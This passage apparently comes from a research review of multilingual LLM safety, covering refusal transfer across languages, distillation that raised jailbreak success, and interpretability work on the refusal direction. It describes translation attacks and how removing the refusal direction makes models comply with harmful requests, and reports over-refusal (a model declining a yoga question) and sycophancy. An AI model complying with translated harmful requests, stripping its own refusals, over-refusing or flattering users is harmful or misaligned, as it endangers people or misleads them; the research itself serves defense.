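Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training on English data alone is not enough to make models safe in other languages. The results for the 70B model support this, since attacks still succeeded 19.8% of the time in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak after English-only training. But the 8B model did better with English alone than with all twelve languages, even though the English set was a twelfth the size. That size difference also weakens the comparison for the 70B model, which might have done better in Slovenian if the English set had matched the twelve-language set's 34,668 pairs.

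English refusals carried over less well in the 70B model than in the 8B model, even though the larger model is better at these languages. After English-only training, the 8B model often replied in English to questions in German, Czech, Slovak or Slovenian, while the 70B model almost always replied in the language of the question. The 8B model may simply have learned to refuse in English whenever a question looked harmful, which is safe but of little use to someone who cannot read English.

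The training may also have partly restored old behaviour, because both models had learned to refuse before other developers removed that ability. In Latvian, however, it did more than that. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the Llama 3 family, lists eight supported languages and warns that Meta had not tuned the models for safety in others. Six of the eight are RefusEU's western languages. The original 8B model's attack success rate averaged 2.0% in those six and 18.5% in RefusEU's other six, with 34.6% in Latvian. English-only training on RefusEU reduced the Latvian rate to 6.2%.

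The test favours this training because the test questions and the training data came from the same generator, with the same crime categories and writing styles. But the models also improved on two outside toxicity tests, where their rates fell from around 20% to below 5%. Scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed, but that test would not reveal over-refusal.

More recent work suggests that over-refusal is a real drawback. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes safety training on a mix of refusals and harmless answers, which helped almost as much in languages absent from the data as in those it covered. However, the trained models often refused a larger share of harmless requests that closely resembled harmful ones. The increase was slight for Apertus and substantial for Olmo, both open models.

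### When a safer teacher makes a model less safe

Distillation is another way to teach refusals. Developers collect answers from a strong "teacher" model and fine-tune a "student" to reproduce them. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes an attempt to do this with OpenAI's o1-mini, which gave harmful answers to only 3.1% of the MultiJail requests. The researchers collected its answers to about 28,000 XSafety prompts in ten languages and trained three small open models on them. The aim was to make the students safer, but their attack success rates on MultiJail rose:

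| Student | Before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Gemma had the largest increase, at 16.6 percentage points. Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's could be due to chance. Gemma got worse in every group of languages, by 14.0 points in high-resource languages and 18.1 in low-resource ones, so the damage also carried over between languages.

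The researchers attribute part of this result to what they call boundary answers. Instead of plainly refusing, o1-mini often discussed a sensitive subject in a careful, harmless way. An automated judge classed 33.1% of its answers as boundary answers and 57.2% as simple refusals. A student model that copies boundary answers may learn to engage with harmful requests without learning the teacher's limits. When the researchers kept only the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than they were originally, and Gemma's increase shrank to 7 points.

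They also suspect that the students magnified the teacher's weaknesses. They think the main cause is that the students forgot some of their earlier safety training, citing lower scores for all three on a mathematics test. But those scores stayed low after the filtering, while Llama and Qwen became safer, so a general loss of ability probably does not explain most of the decline in those two models' safety. Forgetting may matter more for Gemma, which remained less safe than before.

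Swahili and Javanese appear in MultiJail but not in the training data, so they show how training affected languages it did not include. Before training, 87% of Qwen's Swahili answers were irrelevant or incoherent. Training reduced that share by about 10%, and the share of harmful answers rose correspondingly. Qwen became a little better at answering in Swahili but no better at refusing. Llama's share of harmful answers, in contrast, fell by about 3 percentage points in both languages.

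### What predicts transfer

The best predictor of transfer in these experiments is how well the model already handles the language. Li and colleagues measured this by checking, for 200 prompts in each language, whether mGPT's internal representation of a prompt was closest to that of the same prompt in English. The more often it was, the more English training reduced toxicity in that language, with a correlation of 0.73.

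Safety training also tends to transfer better to languages with more pre-training text. In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least text in pre-training. No experiment here separates the amount of pre-training text from the model's ability in each language.

A model that understands a language may still fail to refuse harmful requests in it. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model that correctly answers a general-knowledge question in a language and then complies with a harmful request in the same language. Qwen's results in Swahili also suggest this. A model has to understand a request before it can knowingly refuse it, but better understanding also makes its harmful answers more useful.

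The language of the training data matters as well. Krasnodębska and colleagues trained the 8B model on each of the twelve languages separately. The last column averages their results over the other eleven languages:

| Training language | Attack success rate in that language | Average in the other eleven |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| French | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| German | 1.2% | 6.2% |
| Polish | 3.4% | 8.6% |
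| Slovenian | 1.6% | 11.6% |
| Portuguese | 4.9% | 12.1% |
| Lithuanian | 5.0% | 16.0% |
| Latvian | 8.1% | 22.0% |

Even safety training on Latvian data removed most of the harmful answers in other languages, but English data worked far better. In seven of the eleven other languages, including Latvian, training in English beat training in the language itself. This could be because the model is better at English or because the English data is better, since a language model wrote all the answers and probably wrote worse ones in Latvian. Ivanova found a similar asymmetry inside a model, where what it had learned about refusing in well-aligned languages worked broadly in others, but the reverse often failed.

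Relatedness has a smaller effect. Krasnodębska and colleagues report better transfer between close relatives such as Spanish and Portuguese. In six of the twelve single-language runs, the safest language besides the training language was from the same branch (Romance, Slavic, Germanic or Baltic), compared with two or three expected by chance. But training on a close relative never worked better than training on a well-supported language. For each of the eleven languages apart from English, the best training language besides itself was English or French. Attacks in Lithuanian succeeded 18.0% of the time after training on Latvian, its nearest relative in the set, and 3.4% after training on English.

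The evidence that a shared script helps transfer is the weakest. Li and colleagues found the largest drops in toxicity in Romance and Germanic languages. These use the Latin alphabet, but they are also related to English and have plenty of text. Czech also uses the Latin alphabet, yet it was among the four languages that improved least. Hausa, Igbo and Kamba, three of the five low-resource languages in Shen and colleagues' experiment, are normally written in Latin letters. All twelve RefusEU languages use the Latin alphabet, so the dataset cannot be used to test whether refusals learned in English would carry over equally well to Amharic or Khmer.

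## How models represent harmful requests in other languages

A model that answers a harmful request in Amharic may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and still not refused. The answer can look the same in both cases, so researchers try to tell them apart by examining the numbers that an open model computes between reading a request and writing its first word.

### Hidden states and the refusal direction

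A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Each layer adds to the vector, using information from earlier tokens. The vector at each layer is called the token's hidden state. In a chat model, a few fixed marker tokens come between the user's request and the answer, so their hidden states carry information about the whole request.

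Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless English instructions through each of 13 open chat models. They averaged the hidden states of each group at a marker token and subtracted one average from the other:

$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The result, **r**, is the refusal direction. Each layer and marker token gives a different candidate, so they kept the one that best controlled refusals while changing little else. A single number gives the position of a hidden state **x** along this direction:

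$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \hat{\mathbf{r}} \cdot \mathbf{x}$$

Here **r̂** is **r** scaled to length 1. Removing the direction subtracts this part of the hidden state, and adding the direction shifts the hidden state by **r**:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{removed}} = \mathbf{x} - s(\mathbf{x})\,\hat{\mathbf{r}} \qquad\qquad \mathbf{x}_{\text{added}} = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$$

For example, if each request is represented by two numbers, and harmful requests average (5, 4) while harmless ones average (1, 1), then **r** is (4, 3), which has length 5, and **r̂** is (0.8, 0.6). The harmful average has a score of 6.4 and the harmless average has a score of 1.4. Removing the direction gives both a score of 0, and adding **r** to the harmless average moves it to (5, 4), the harmful average.

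Removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The experiments covered models with up to 72 billion parameters but used only English requests.

Later work, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), finds that refusal involves more than one direction. The extra directions seem to matter less across languages. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) fitted five directions to each of three small models, and only the strongest one also separated harmful from harmless requests in most other languages.

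### One direction in fourteen languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the English direction also controls refusals in other languages. They built a dataset, PolyRefuse, by translating harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages with Google Translate. Its test set has 572 harmful requests per language. They tested models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, translated the answers back into English, and used the WildGuard classifier to label them as refusals or compliance.

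Removing the English direction made every model comply with substantially more harmful requests in every language. Even in Yoruba, where Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of them, the rate rose to 87%. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests worked about as well, usually raising compliance to nearly 90% or higher. Adding a direction lowered compliance. Adding the English one reduced Gemma's rate to 0% in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

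The effect was specific to this direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing it cut English refusals from 99% to 2% and barely changed the model's score on a general-knowledge test. Removing two other vectors, computed the same way at other layers, left refusals at 100% and 55%.

Wang and colleagues also compared the directions themselves and found that they were roughly parallel across languages. What differed was how clearly the model separated harmful from harmless requests. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own group, *a*, with its average distance to the other group, *b*:

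$$\text{silhouette} = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Averaged over all points, the score is close to 1 for two tight, distant groups and close to 0 for groups that overlap.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, compliance | Llama 3.1 8B, silhouette | Gemma 2 9B, compliance | Gemma 2 9B, silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
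| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

A model can use the same refusal direction in two languages but separate harmful from harmless requests poorly in one of them, because refusal depends on how far a request lies along the direction. Suppose a model refuses when a request's score along the direction exceeds 5. In English, harmful requests average 8 and harmless ones 2. In another language, the averages are 5 and 3, so the model answers about half of the harmful requests. Removing the direction sets every score to 0 and ends refusals in both languages. Adding 5 to every score produces refusals in both. These interventions show that the direction controls refusals, but each puts every request on the same side of the threshold, so they cannot show whether the model would have refused a request without the intervention.

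Wang and colleagues conclude that insufficient separation between harmful and harmless requests is a key reason why translation attacks work. Gemma's results fit this well, since its compliance rises as the silhouette score falls. Llama's results don't fit, because its silhouette score is higher in Yoruba than in German, yet it complied with 83% of the Yoruba requests and 3.5% of the German ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group that is still too close to the harmless group. If so, the silhouette score is a poor guide to refusals in Llama.

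Before computing a direction for each language, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse in that language. The parallel directions therefore show that the model has similar representations of requests it is likely to refuse across languages, but they do not show this for all harmful requests.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in PolyRefuse. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with these results:

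| Language | Compliance, unmodified | English direction removed | English direction added | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% | 0.065 |

Compliance in Tajik can rise by only 8 percentage points, so the raw increase says little about the strength of the effect. Ivanova therefore divides the increase by the largest increase possible:

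$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{post}} - c_{\text{base}}}{1 - c_{\text{base}}}$$

Here *c*<sub>base</sub> is the compliance rate before removing a direction and *c*<sub>post</sub> is the rate afterwards. For the English direction applied to Tajik, Δ = (0.991 − 0.920) / (1 − 0.920) = 0.89, which means that removing the English direction eliminated 89% of the refusals in Tajik.

The next table gives Δ for directions computed from each of the four languages. A value near 1 means removing the direction ended nearly all refusals, and a negative value means the model refused more after the removal.

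| Source of the direction | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Belarusian | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Bashkir | 0.01 | 0.25 | −1.30 | −0.91 |
| Tajik | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The English direction worked in every language tested, and the Belarusian one worked well except on Bashkir. The Bashkir and Tajik directions mostly failed, even on the languages they came from. Ivanova concludes that these two directions do not reliably affect refusals in any language tested. That is slightly too strong for the Tajik direction, which ended 63% of the refusals in Belarusian and 30% of those in English.

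The values for Bashkir and Tajik as targets are also imprecise. The unmodified model refused only about 46 of the 572 Tajik requests, so a few changed answers shift Δ a lot. Ivanova's 95% interval for compliance after removing the Tajik direction from Tajik is 89.9% to 94.1%, which corresponds to a Δ between −0.26 and 0.26. The estimates for the failures on English are much more precise, because the model initially refused nearly all of those requests.

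The way a direction is computed may explain much of the failure. The difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests captures refusal only if the model tends to refuse the harmful ones. In Tajik it rarely does, so the difference may reflect topic or wording instead. The choice of layer also matters. At layer 30, which Ivanova used for every language, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, with a cosine of −0.01 (1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite). The Bashkir and English directions were closer at layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik and English directions were closest at layers 20 to 25.

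Google translated the requests, and Ivanova, who knows Russian, Turkish and Persian but none of the three target languages, checked the translations. Bashkir is the hardest of the three to check this way. The translations may have lost some of the requests' harmful meaning, which would both raise compliance and lower the silhouette score.

### Literal and localised requests in four African languages

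*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* tests whether harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili move a model's hidden states along the English refusal direction at all. The researchers built a dataset for this, LoDNA, from an English set of questions that models should decline. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions to make a literal version, then rewrote each one as people in their own community would put it. To take a harmless example, a question about the price of baseball tickets might become one about a local football match.

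The study covers Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each language, it subtracts the average hidden state on harmless text from the average on harmful requests, then measures how much of the English refusal direction this difference contains. The measure is called the signed retained component:

$$\text{retained} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_{\text{English}} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{L}}{\mathbf{r}_{\text{English}} \cdot \mathbf{r}_{\text{English}}} \times 100\%$$

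Suppose the English difference is (4, 3) and the difference in another language is (1, 2). The top of the fraction is 4×1 + 3×2 = 10 and the bottom is 4×4 + 3×3 = 25, so the language retains 40%. If its difference were (−3, 4), the top would be −12 + 12 = 0 and the language would retain nothing. That difference has the same length as the English one, 5, so the model would separate the average harmful request from the average harmless one as widely as in English, but in a different direction.

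At layer 16, the literal requests gave these values:

| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Eleven of the twelve values are below 10%, and six are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, at 27.3% for literal requests and 27.7% for localised ones. Localising the requests also had little effect on the other values. Within each language, the difference vectors for literal and localised requests were nearly parallel, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.996.

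The choice of harmless text is a serious weakness. The English examples come from a dataset about prompt safety, the Twi examples from a collection of translated sentences, and the others from general instruction datasets. Each difference between harmful and harmless text therefore reflects topic, style and format as well as harm, which could hide a shared harm signal. The literal and localised differences also subtract the same harmless average, which could help explain why they are so similar.

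The study lacks a comparison language and argues that no suitable one exists among models of this size. But Llama 3.1 8B refuses reliably in German, so German could have shown how much of the English direction a well-protected language retains. Ifebi and colleagues give a hint with their measurements of the angle between the parts of the hidden state that encode harm in English and in other languages. They found angles of 40 to 65 degrees even for Spanish, Chinese, German and French, and about 85 to 90 degrees, close to perpendicular, for low-resource languages such as Yoruba and Zulu.

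The main results also come from hidden states rather than from answers. The researchers considered automated judges too unreliable for these languages, so they report no attack success rates. Native speakers who read some of the generated answers described Llama as refusing comparatively well in Swahili, which is consistent with its higher retained component. The probability that a model would open with one of several stock refusals averaged 1.05% for literal requests and 1.15% for localised ones. A model that repeats itself or switches language would also get a low figure, and the native speakers often saw both problems.

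### How far universality holds

Both papers limit Wang and colleagues' findings but don't refute them. Ivanova's experiments support the most important finding, that one direction controls refusals across languages. Removing the English direction ended most of the remaining refusals, even in Bashkir and Tajik. Adding it was less effective but still turned more than half of the answers in those languages into refusals.

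Wang and colleagues limited their claim to directions computed from "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which the model already refuses reliably. The poor transfer of directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik doesn't contradict that claim, only the broader reading that a direction computed from any language would work everywhere. Wang and colleagues had also found that directions computed from Yoruba transferred poorly, and Ivanova shows that this problem is not unique to Yoruba.

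*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* is better evidence on whether harmful requests trigger the English direction than on whether the direction affects a model's behavior. The researchers did not add or remove the direction, and they describe their evidence as correlational. When others have intervened on the direction, it has usually had an effect. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that adding a direction computed only from English made four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, safer in Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Igala, but it also identifies conditions in which this fails.

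### Detecting harm and refusing

The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests that a model mostly refuses with harmless ones that it mostly answers, so it could represent the harm, the decision to refuse, or both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two in three small models, using English requests.

One study examined requests that models handled wrongly, such as harmful ones they answered and harmless ones they refused. At the last token of the request, hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, so a harmful request that got an answer still resembled the harmful requests that were refused. At the last marker token after the request, hidden states grouped mainly by whether the model would answer or refuse, so the same request resembled harmless ones.

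Zhao and colleagues computed a separate direction at each position. To test both, they followed a harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Either direction can make a model refuse an ordinary harmless request. In this test, however, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the reply from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without refusing it, at least in English.

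Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, looked for the same gap in other languages. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and tested three models. Refusals of harmful requests fell from an average of 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in six low-resource ones. These are some of the rates behind the averages:

| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
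|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% | 92.7% | 97.9% |
| Thai | 81.5% | 71.3% | 92.8% |
| Khmer | 31.1% | 44.8% | 74.3% |
| Swahili | 22.9% | 38.6% | 86.2% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% | 20.8% | 66.6% |
| Amharic | 4.4% | 9.8% | 72.7% |

Aziz and colleagues then used the same method as for the refusal direction to compute one direction from ten high-resource languages, and scored every request along it. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. This held in many cases where the model seldom refused, so a signal related to harm was present but usually did not lead to a refusal.

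The likely reason is that scores were lower overall in low-resource languages. Suppose again that a model refuses requests scoring above 5, and that in English harmful requests average 8 and harmless ones 2. If both averages fall by 4 in Khmer, to 4 and −2, the gap between them stays the same, but most harmful requests no longer reach the threshold. Consistent with this, Qwen needed a larger addition of the direction to reach its highest refusal rate in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

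This result and the overlap that Wang and colleagues and Ivanova found can both hold, because the measures differ. The silhouette score uses distances over the whole hidden state, while Aziz and colleagues look along one direction. Suppose a hidden state had just two numbers. The first is 4 for every harmful request and 0 for every harmless one, while the second varies from −100 to 100 in both groups. The silhouette score would be close to 0, even though the first number separates the groups perfectly.

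Researchers may be able to read a signal out of a hidden state that the model doesn't use, and that signal may reflect something other than harm. The harmful requests in PolyRefuse come from attack datasets and the harmless ones from a set of everyday instructions, so the groups also differ in topic and vocabulary. Ifebi and colleagues used a stricter comparison, in which each harmless request was identical to a harmful one except for the harmful phrase. The signal remained strong in Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, but it fell nearly to chance level in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu.

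In languages with a moderate amount of data, the harm signal usually exists but is too weak or too poorly aligned with the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In the languages with the least data, the signal may be missing. This second conclusion is less certain because Ifebi and colleagues relied on Google Translate, and one mistranslated phrase can erase the only difference between two matched requests.

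Even a strong signal does not guarantee a refusal. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on hidden states and added the direction whenever it labelled a request harmful. In Amharic, the classifier caught 83.6% of the harmful requests to Qwen, but the model still failed to refuse most of those. Some of these failures may be nonsense rather than harmful answers, since the native speakers who read Qwen's Amharic output for the LoDNA study found corrupted script and switches into Chinese. Nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures, by contrast, were requests that the classifier had missed.

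Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, traced how Sarvam-30B, a larger model built for Indian languages, goes from detecting harm to refusing. In the middle layers, the harm directions for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam were close to the English one (cosine similarity of about 0.90), though the English signal was stronger. The change that accompanies a refusal happened mostly in the last layers and was almost perpendicular to the harm direction.

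Sarvam-30B sends each token through a few of its many small sub-networks, called experts. In the middle of the model, five to seven of the ten experts most closely linked to harm in English were also in the top ten for each Indian language. In the last layer, at most two were. Detection was therefore largely shared across languages, while the final steps depended more on the language. Detection still influenced those final steps. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction in a middle layer at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones.

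Model size limits all of these conclusions. Apart from Sarvam-30B and the 70-billion-parameter model, the models tested outside English were mostly small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and many requests in low-resource languages are too hard for such models. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify what was being requested 99.2% of the time in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of the time in four lower-resource languages. The other models tested managed 60.1% to 94.7%. A small model might detect an alarming word without understanding the request, leaving it with a harm signal but little basis for a decision. Size does not explain every difference, however, since Gemma 2 9B refused 72.7% of the harmful Amharic requests and the similarly sized Llama 3.1 8B refused 9.8%.

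## Whether heavy token splitting weakens refusals

Shah and colleagues propose that models may answer harmful requests in languages such as Amharic or Khmer because the tokenizer splits the text so heavily, and they say they have causal evidence for this. Their experiment does not support so strong a claim. Splitting may well contribute, but refusals differ widely between models that share a tokenizer, and models sometimes refuse harmful requests more often in the more heavily split language.

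### The proposed mechanism

The hypothesis is that when a harmful word is split into many tokens, the model's early layers have to reassemble it, and it may then fail to trigger a refusal learned on whole-word tokens. Shah and colleagues suggest that safety concepts hold together only loosely when words are fragmented, so the model falls back on its tendency to agree with the user.

The toy tokenizer built earlier from English and Amharic text encodes "hot" as one token but splits its Amharic equivalent, ትኩስ, into eight, none of which means anything alone. If such splitting weakens refusals, models whose tokenizers split a language into more pieces should refuse less often in that language, other things being equal.

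Whether the model reassembles a split word's meaning is harder to observe. A token's hidden state can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so the meaning of ትኩስ cannot be complete before its last fragment. If reassembly fails, the model should also do worse on harmless tasks in the language, and its hidden states should contain little information about whether a request is harmful. Failed reassembly does not explain the Amharic results well, because Aziz and colleagues' classifier detected most harmful Amharic requests from Qwen2.5 7B's hidden states, although the model rarely refused them. Ifebi and colleagues found the weakest separation between harmful and harmless requests in Guaraní, which uses the Latin alphabet. They also found that languages with poor separation by the middle layers did not recover it later. Either early damage from splitting or a shortage of training text would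 produce that pattern.

If the last step is right, a model can detect harm and still answer because it learned to refuse from input that was tokenized differently. Training on safety examples in the heavily split language should then help, even with the same tokenizer. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training that included Bengali requests cut the failure rate in Bengali from 22.2% to 3.8% for Qwen3-8B and from 14.0% to 2.2% for Llama 3 8B, with the tokenizers unchanged. These results contradict Shah and colleagues' claim that an inefficient tokenizer permanently limits how safe a model can become in a language. Heavy splitting does not prevent a model from learning to refuse, though it could still make refusals harder to learn.

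### Agreeing or declining in 38 languages

Shah and colleagues studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's opinion whether or not the opinion is right. They wrote opinionated prompts on 33 topics, such as diets, immigration and tax evasion, and paired each prompt with two answers, one that agrees with the user and one that declines to agree. Six models had to choose between the answers for 150 prompts per topic in each of 38 languages, for a total of 1,128,600 choices.

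The models wrote nothing themselves. The researchers scored each ready-made answer by its average log-probability per token, where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the model gives to the *i*-th of the answer's *N* tokens after reading the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_N}{N}$$

The choice counted as sycophantic if the agreeing answer scored higher. This method doesn't require judging broken Khmer or Lao text, which is an advantage over most of the jailbreak studies.

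The researchers sorted the languages into 19 high-resource, 14 low-resource and five zero-shot languages. They call Khmer, Lao, Burmese, Assamese and Odia zero-shot because these languages are nearly absent from instruction data. The table shows how often each model preferred the agreeing answer.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
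| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

Every model was most sycophantic in the zero-shot languages. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, did about as well in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. Most of the low-resource languages are South Asian.

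The gap between high-resource and zero-shot languages was about as large on neutral topics as on the four topics the researchers class as safety-critical, which include illegal activities and substance use. For Qwen2.5, the gap was 18.2 percentage points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones. The two gaps differed by less than 4 points in five models and by 6.3 points in Sarvam-M. Some models preferred the agreeing answer more than 70% of the time on safety-critical topics in languages such as Khmer and Lao.

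Shah and colleagues then modelled the sycophancy rate *R* of each language *l* with a linear regression:

$$R_l = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Tier}_l + \beta_2\,\text{Family}_l + \beta_3\,\text{Script}_l + \varepsilon$$

Resource tier alone explained from 32% (Llama) to 72% (Sarvam-M) of the variation across languages. Adding language family and script raised these shares to 61% and 91%. Khmer, Lao and Burmese scripts were associated with more sycophancy, and Latin and Devanagari with less. The researchers interpret this as a sign that splitting damages the model's comprehension of a text.

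### Whether the evidence is causal

The regression includes script instead of fertility, and 13 of the 18 scripts are each used by only one of the study's languages. The effect of Khmer script therefore cannot be separated from other factors specific to Khmer, including its shortage of text and the quality of the translations. Adding terms to a regression also never lowers the share of variation it explains. Devanagari is a difficult case for the hypothesis because general-purpose tokenizers usually split it more than Latin text.

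Shah and colleagues examine fertility only in separate correlations, which they show as scatter plots without reporting the coefficients. They describe strong positive correlations for the general-purpose models. Languages with little training text usually get few tokens of their own, so fertility would correlate with sycophancy even if the shortage of text were the only cause. Comparing languages within one resource tier would have been a better test.

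Counting tokens per space-separated word inflates the fertility values for Khmer, Lao and Burmese, three of the five zero-shot languages. It also inflates them for Thai, Chinese and Japanese, but those are in the high-resource tier, where the inflation should weaken the correlation. It is hard to say which distortion is larger without the underlying numbers.

Splitting can also affect the sycophancy score directly. Suppose answers A and B have four words each and every word is one token. Each word has a log-probability of −2 in A and −2.5 in B, so A wins on average log-probability per token. Now suppose the tokenizer splits each word of B into three tokens. The first token still has a log-probability of −2.5, but the other two have −0.1 each, because the start of a word usually makes the rest easy to predict. B's average rises to −10.8/12 = −0.9, so B wins even though it is still the less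 probable answer overall.

This matters only if the two answers differ in how they are split into tokens or how predictable those tokens are, and they may well differ. In the examples Shah and colleagues print, the agreeing answer repeats more of the user's words. A model can predict repeated tokens from the repetition alone, so heavy splitting could favour the agreeing answer on any topic. That would fit the similar gaps for neutral and dangerous topics, but no one has checked whether it explains them.

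A model with no preference would score about 50%. Four of the six zero-shot averages lie between 45% and 57%, so much of the increase could have arisen because the models couldn't tell the two answers apart. That would not explain the rates above 70% in individual languages.

Shah and colleagues base their causal claim on Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M. They say that both have tokenizers built to handle Indian scripts efficiently, and that both do well in languages written in those scripts but fail in languages such as Khmer. They conclude that "safety alignment is intrinsically bound to vocabulary coverage".

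*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) compared the vocabularies of 14 tokenizers and found that Sarvam-M's has the same merges as Tekken, a general-purpose tokenizer from Mistral. It has no tokens for Odia script and needs 18.18 tokens per Odia word. Shravan was promoting a rival tokenizer, but a shared merge table is easy to verify. Sarvam-M's good results in Indian languages therefore did not come from a vocabulary made for them, and its training data is the more likely cause. Tekken may still split Indian languages less than Mistral 7B's much smaller vocabulary does, but Sarvam-M and Mistral 7B also differ in size and training.

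The plots also give reason to doubt that fertility causes sycophancy. Shah and colleagues report that the two are not clearly related in Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, and attribute this to custom vocabularies. But if fertility caused sycophancy, a better tokenizer should lower both together and leave the relationship intact. The relationship disappears in the two models with the most relevant training, which suggests that the training matters more than fertility.

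Even a proven effect on sycophancy would not show whether heavy token splitting weakens refusals. Only four of the 33 topics are safety-critical, and a model could prefer a Lao answer that calls taxation theft but still refuse a Lao request for help evading tax.

### Twelve South Asian languages

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri studied the tokenizer in a different way in IndicSafe. They wrote 500 prompts about South Asian subjects such as caste, religion and politics, including 125 harmless controls, and native speakers translated them into 12 languages. Of 60,000 answers from ten models, GPT-4o labelled 50.5% safe, 18.7% unsafe, 18.4% refusals and 12.4% ambiguous.

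All 12 versions of a prompt received the same label 12.8% of the time. Agreement across all 12 is a demanding standard, because even if each language independently gave a model's usual label 84% of the time, all 12 would agree in only about 12% of cases. The differences between languages were still substantial. Answers in Hindi and Marathi were more often safe, while those in Odia, Kannada and Punjabi were more often refusals or ambiguous.

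Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found no unknown tokens, so they concluded that gaps in script coverage did not cause these differences. The two tokenizers they checked, from IndicBERT and XLM-R, averaged 1.33 and 1.47 tokens per word, and the difference between them was nearly the same in every language. But neither IndicBERT nor XLM-R was among the ten models tested, and a tokenizer can split words heavily without producing unknown tokens.

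The tested models' own tokenizers probably split the text much more. Shravan measured 16.78 tokens per word for Odia and 1.24 for English on Llama 3.1 8B, and IndicSafe tests the largest model in the same family. Odia takes 6.79 tokens per word on GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model with essentially the same tokenizer as GPT-4o.

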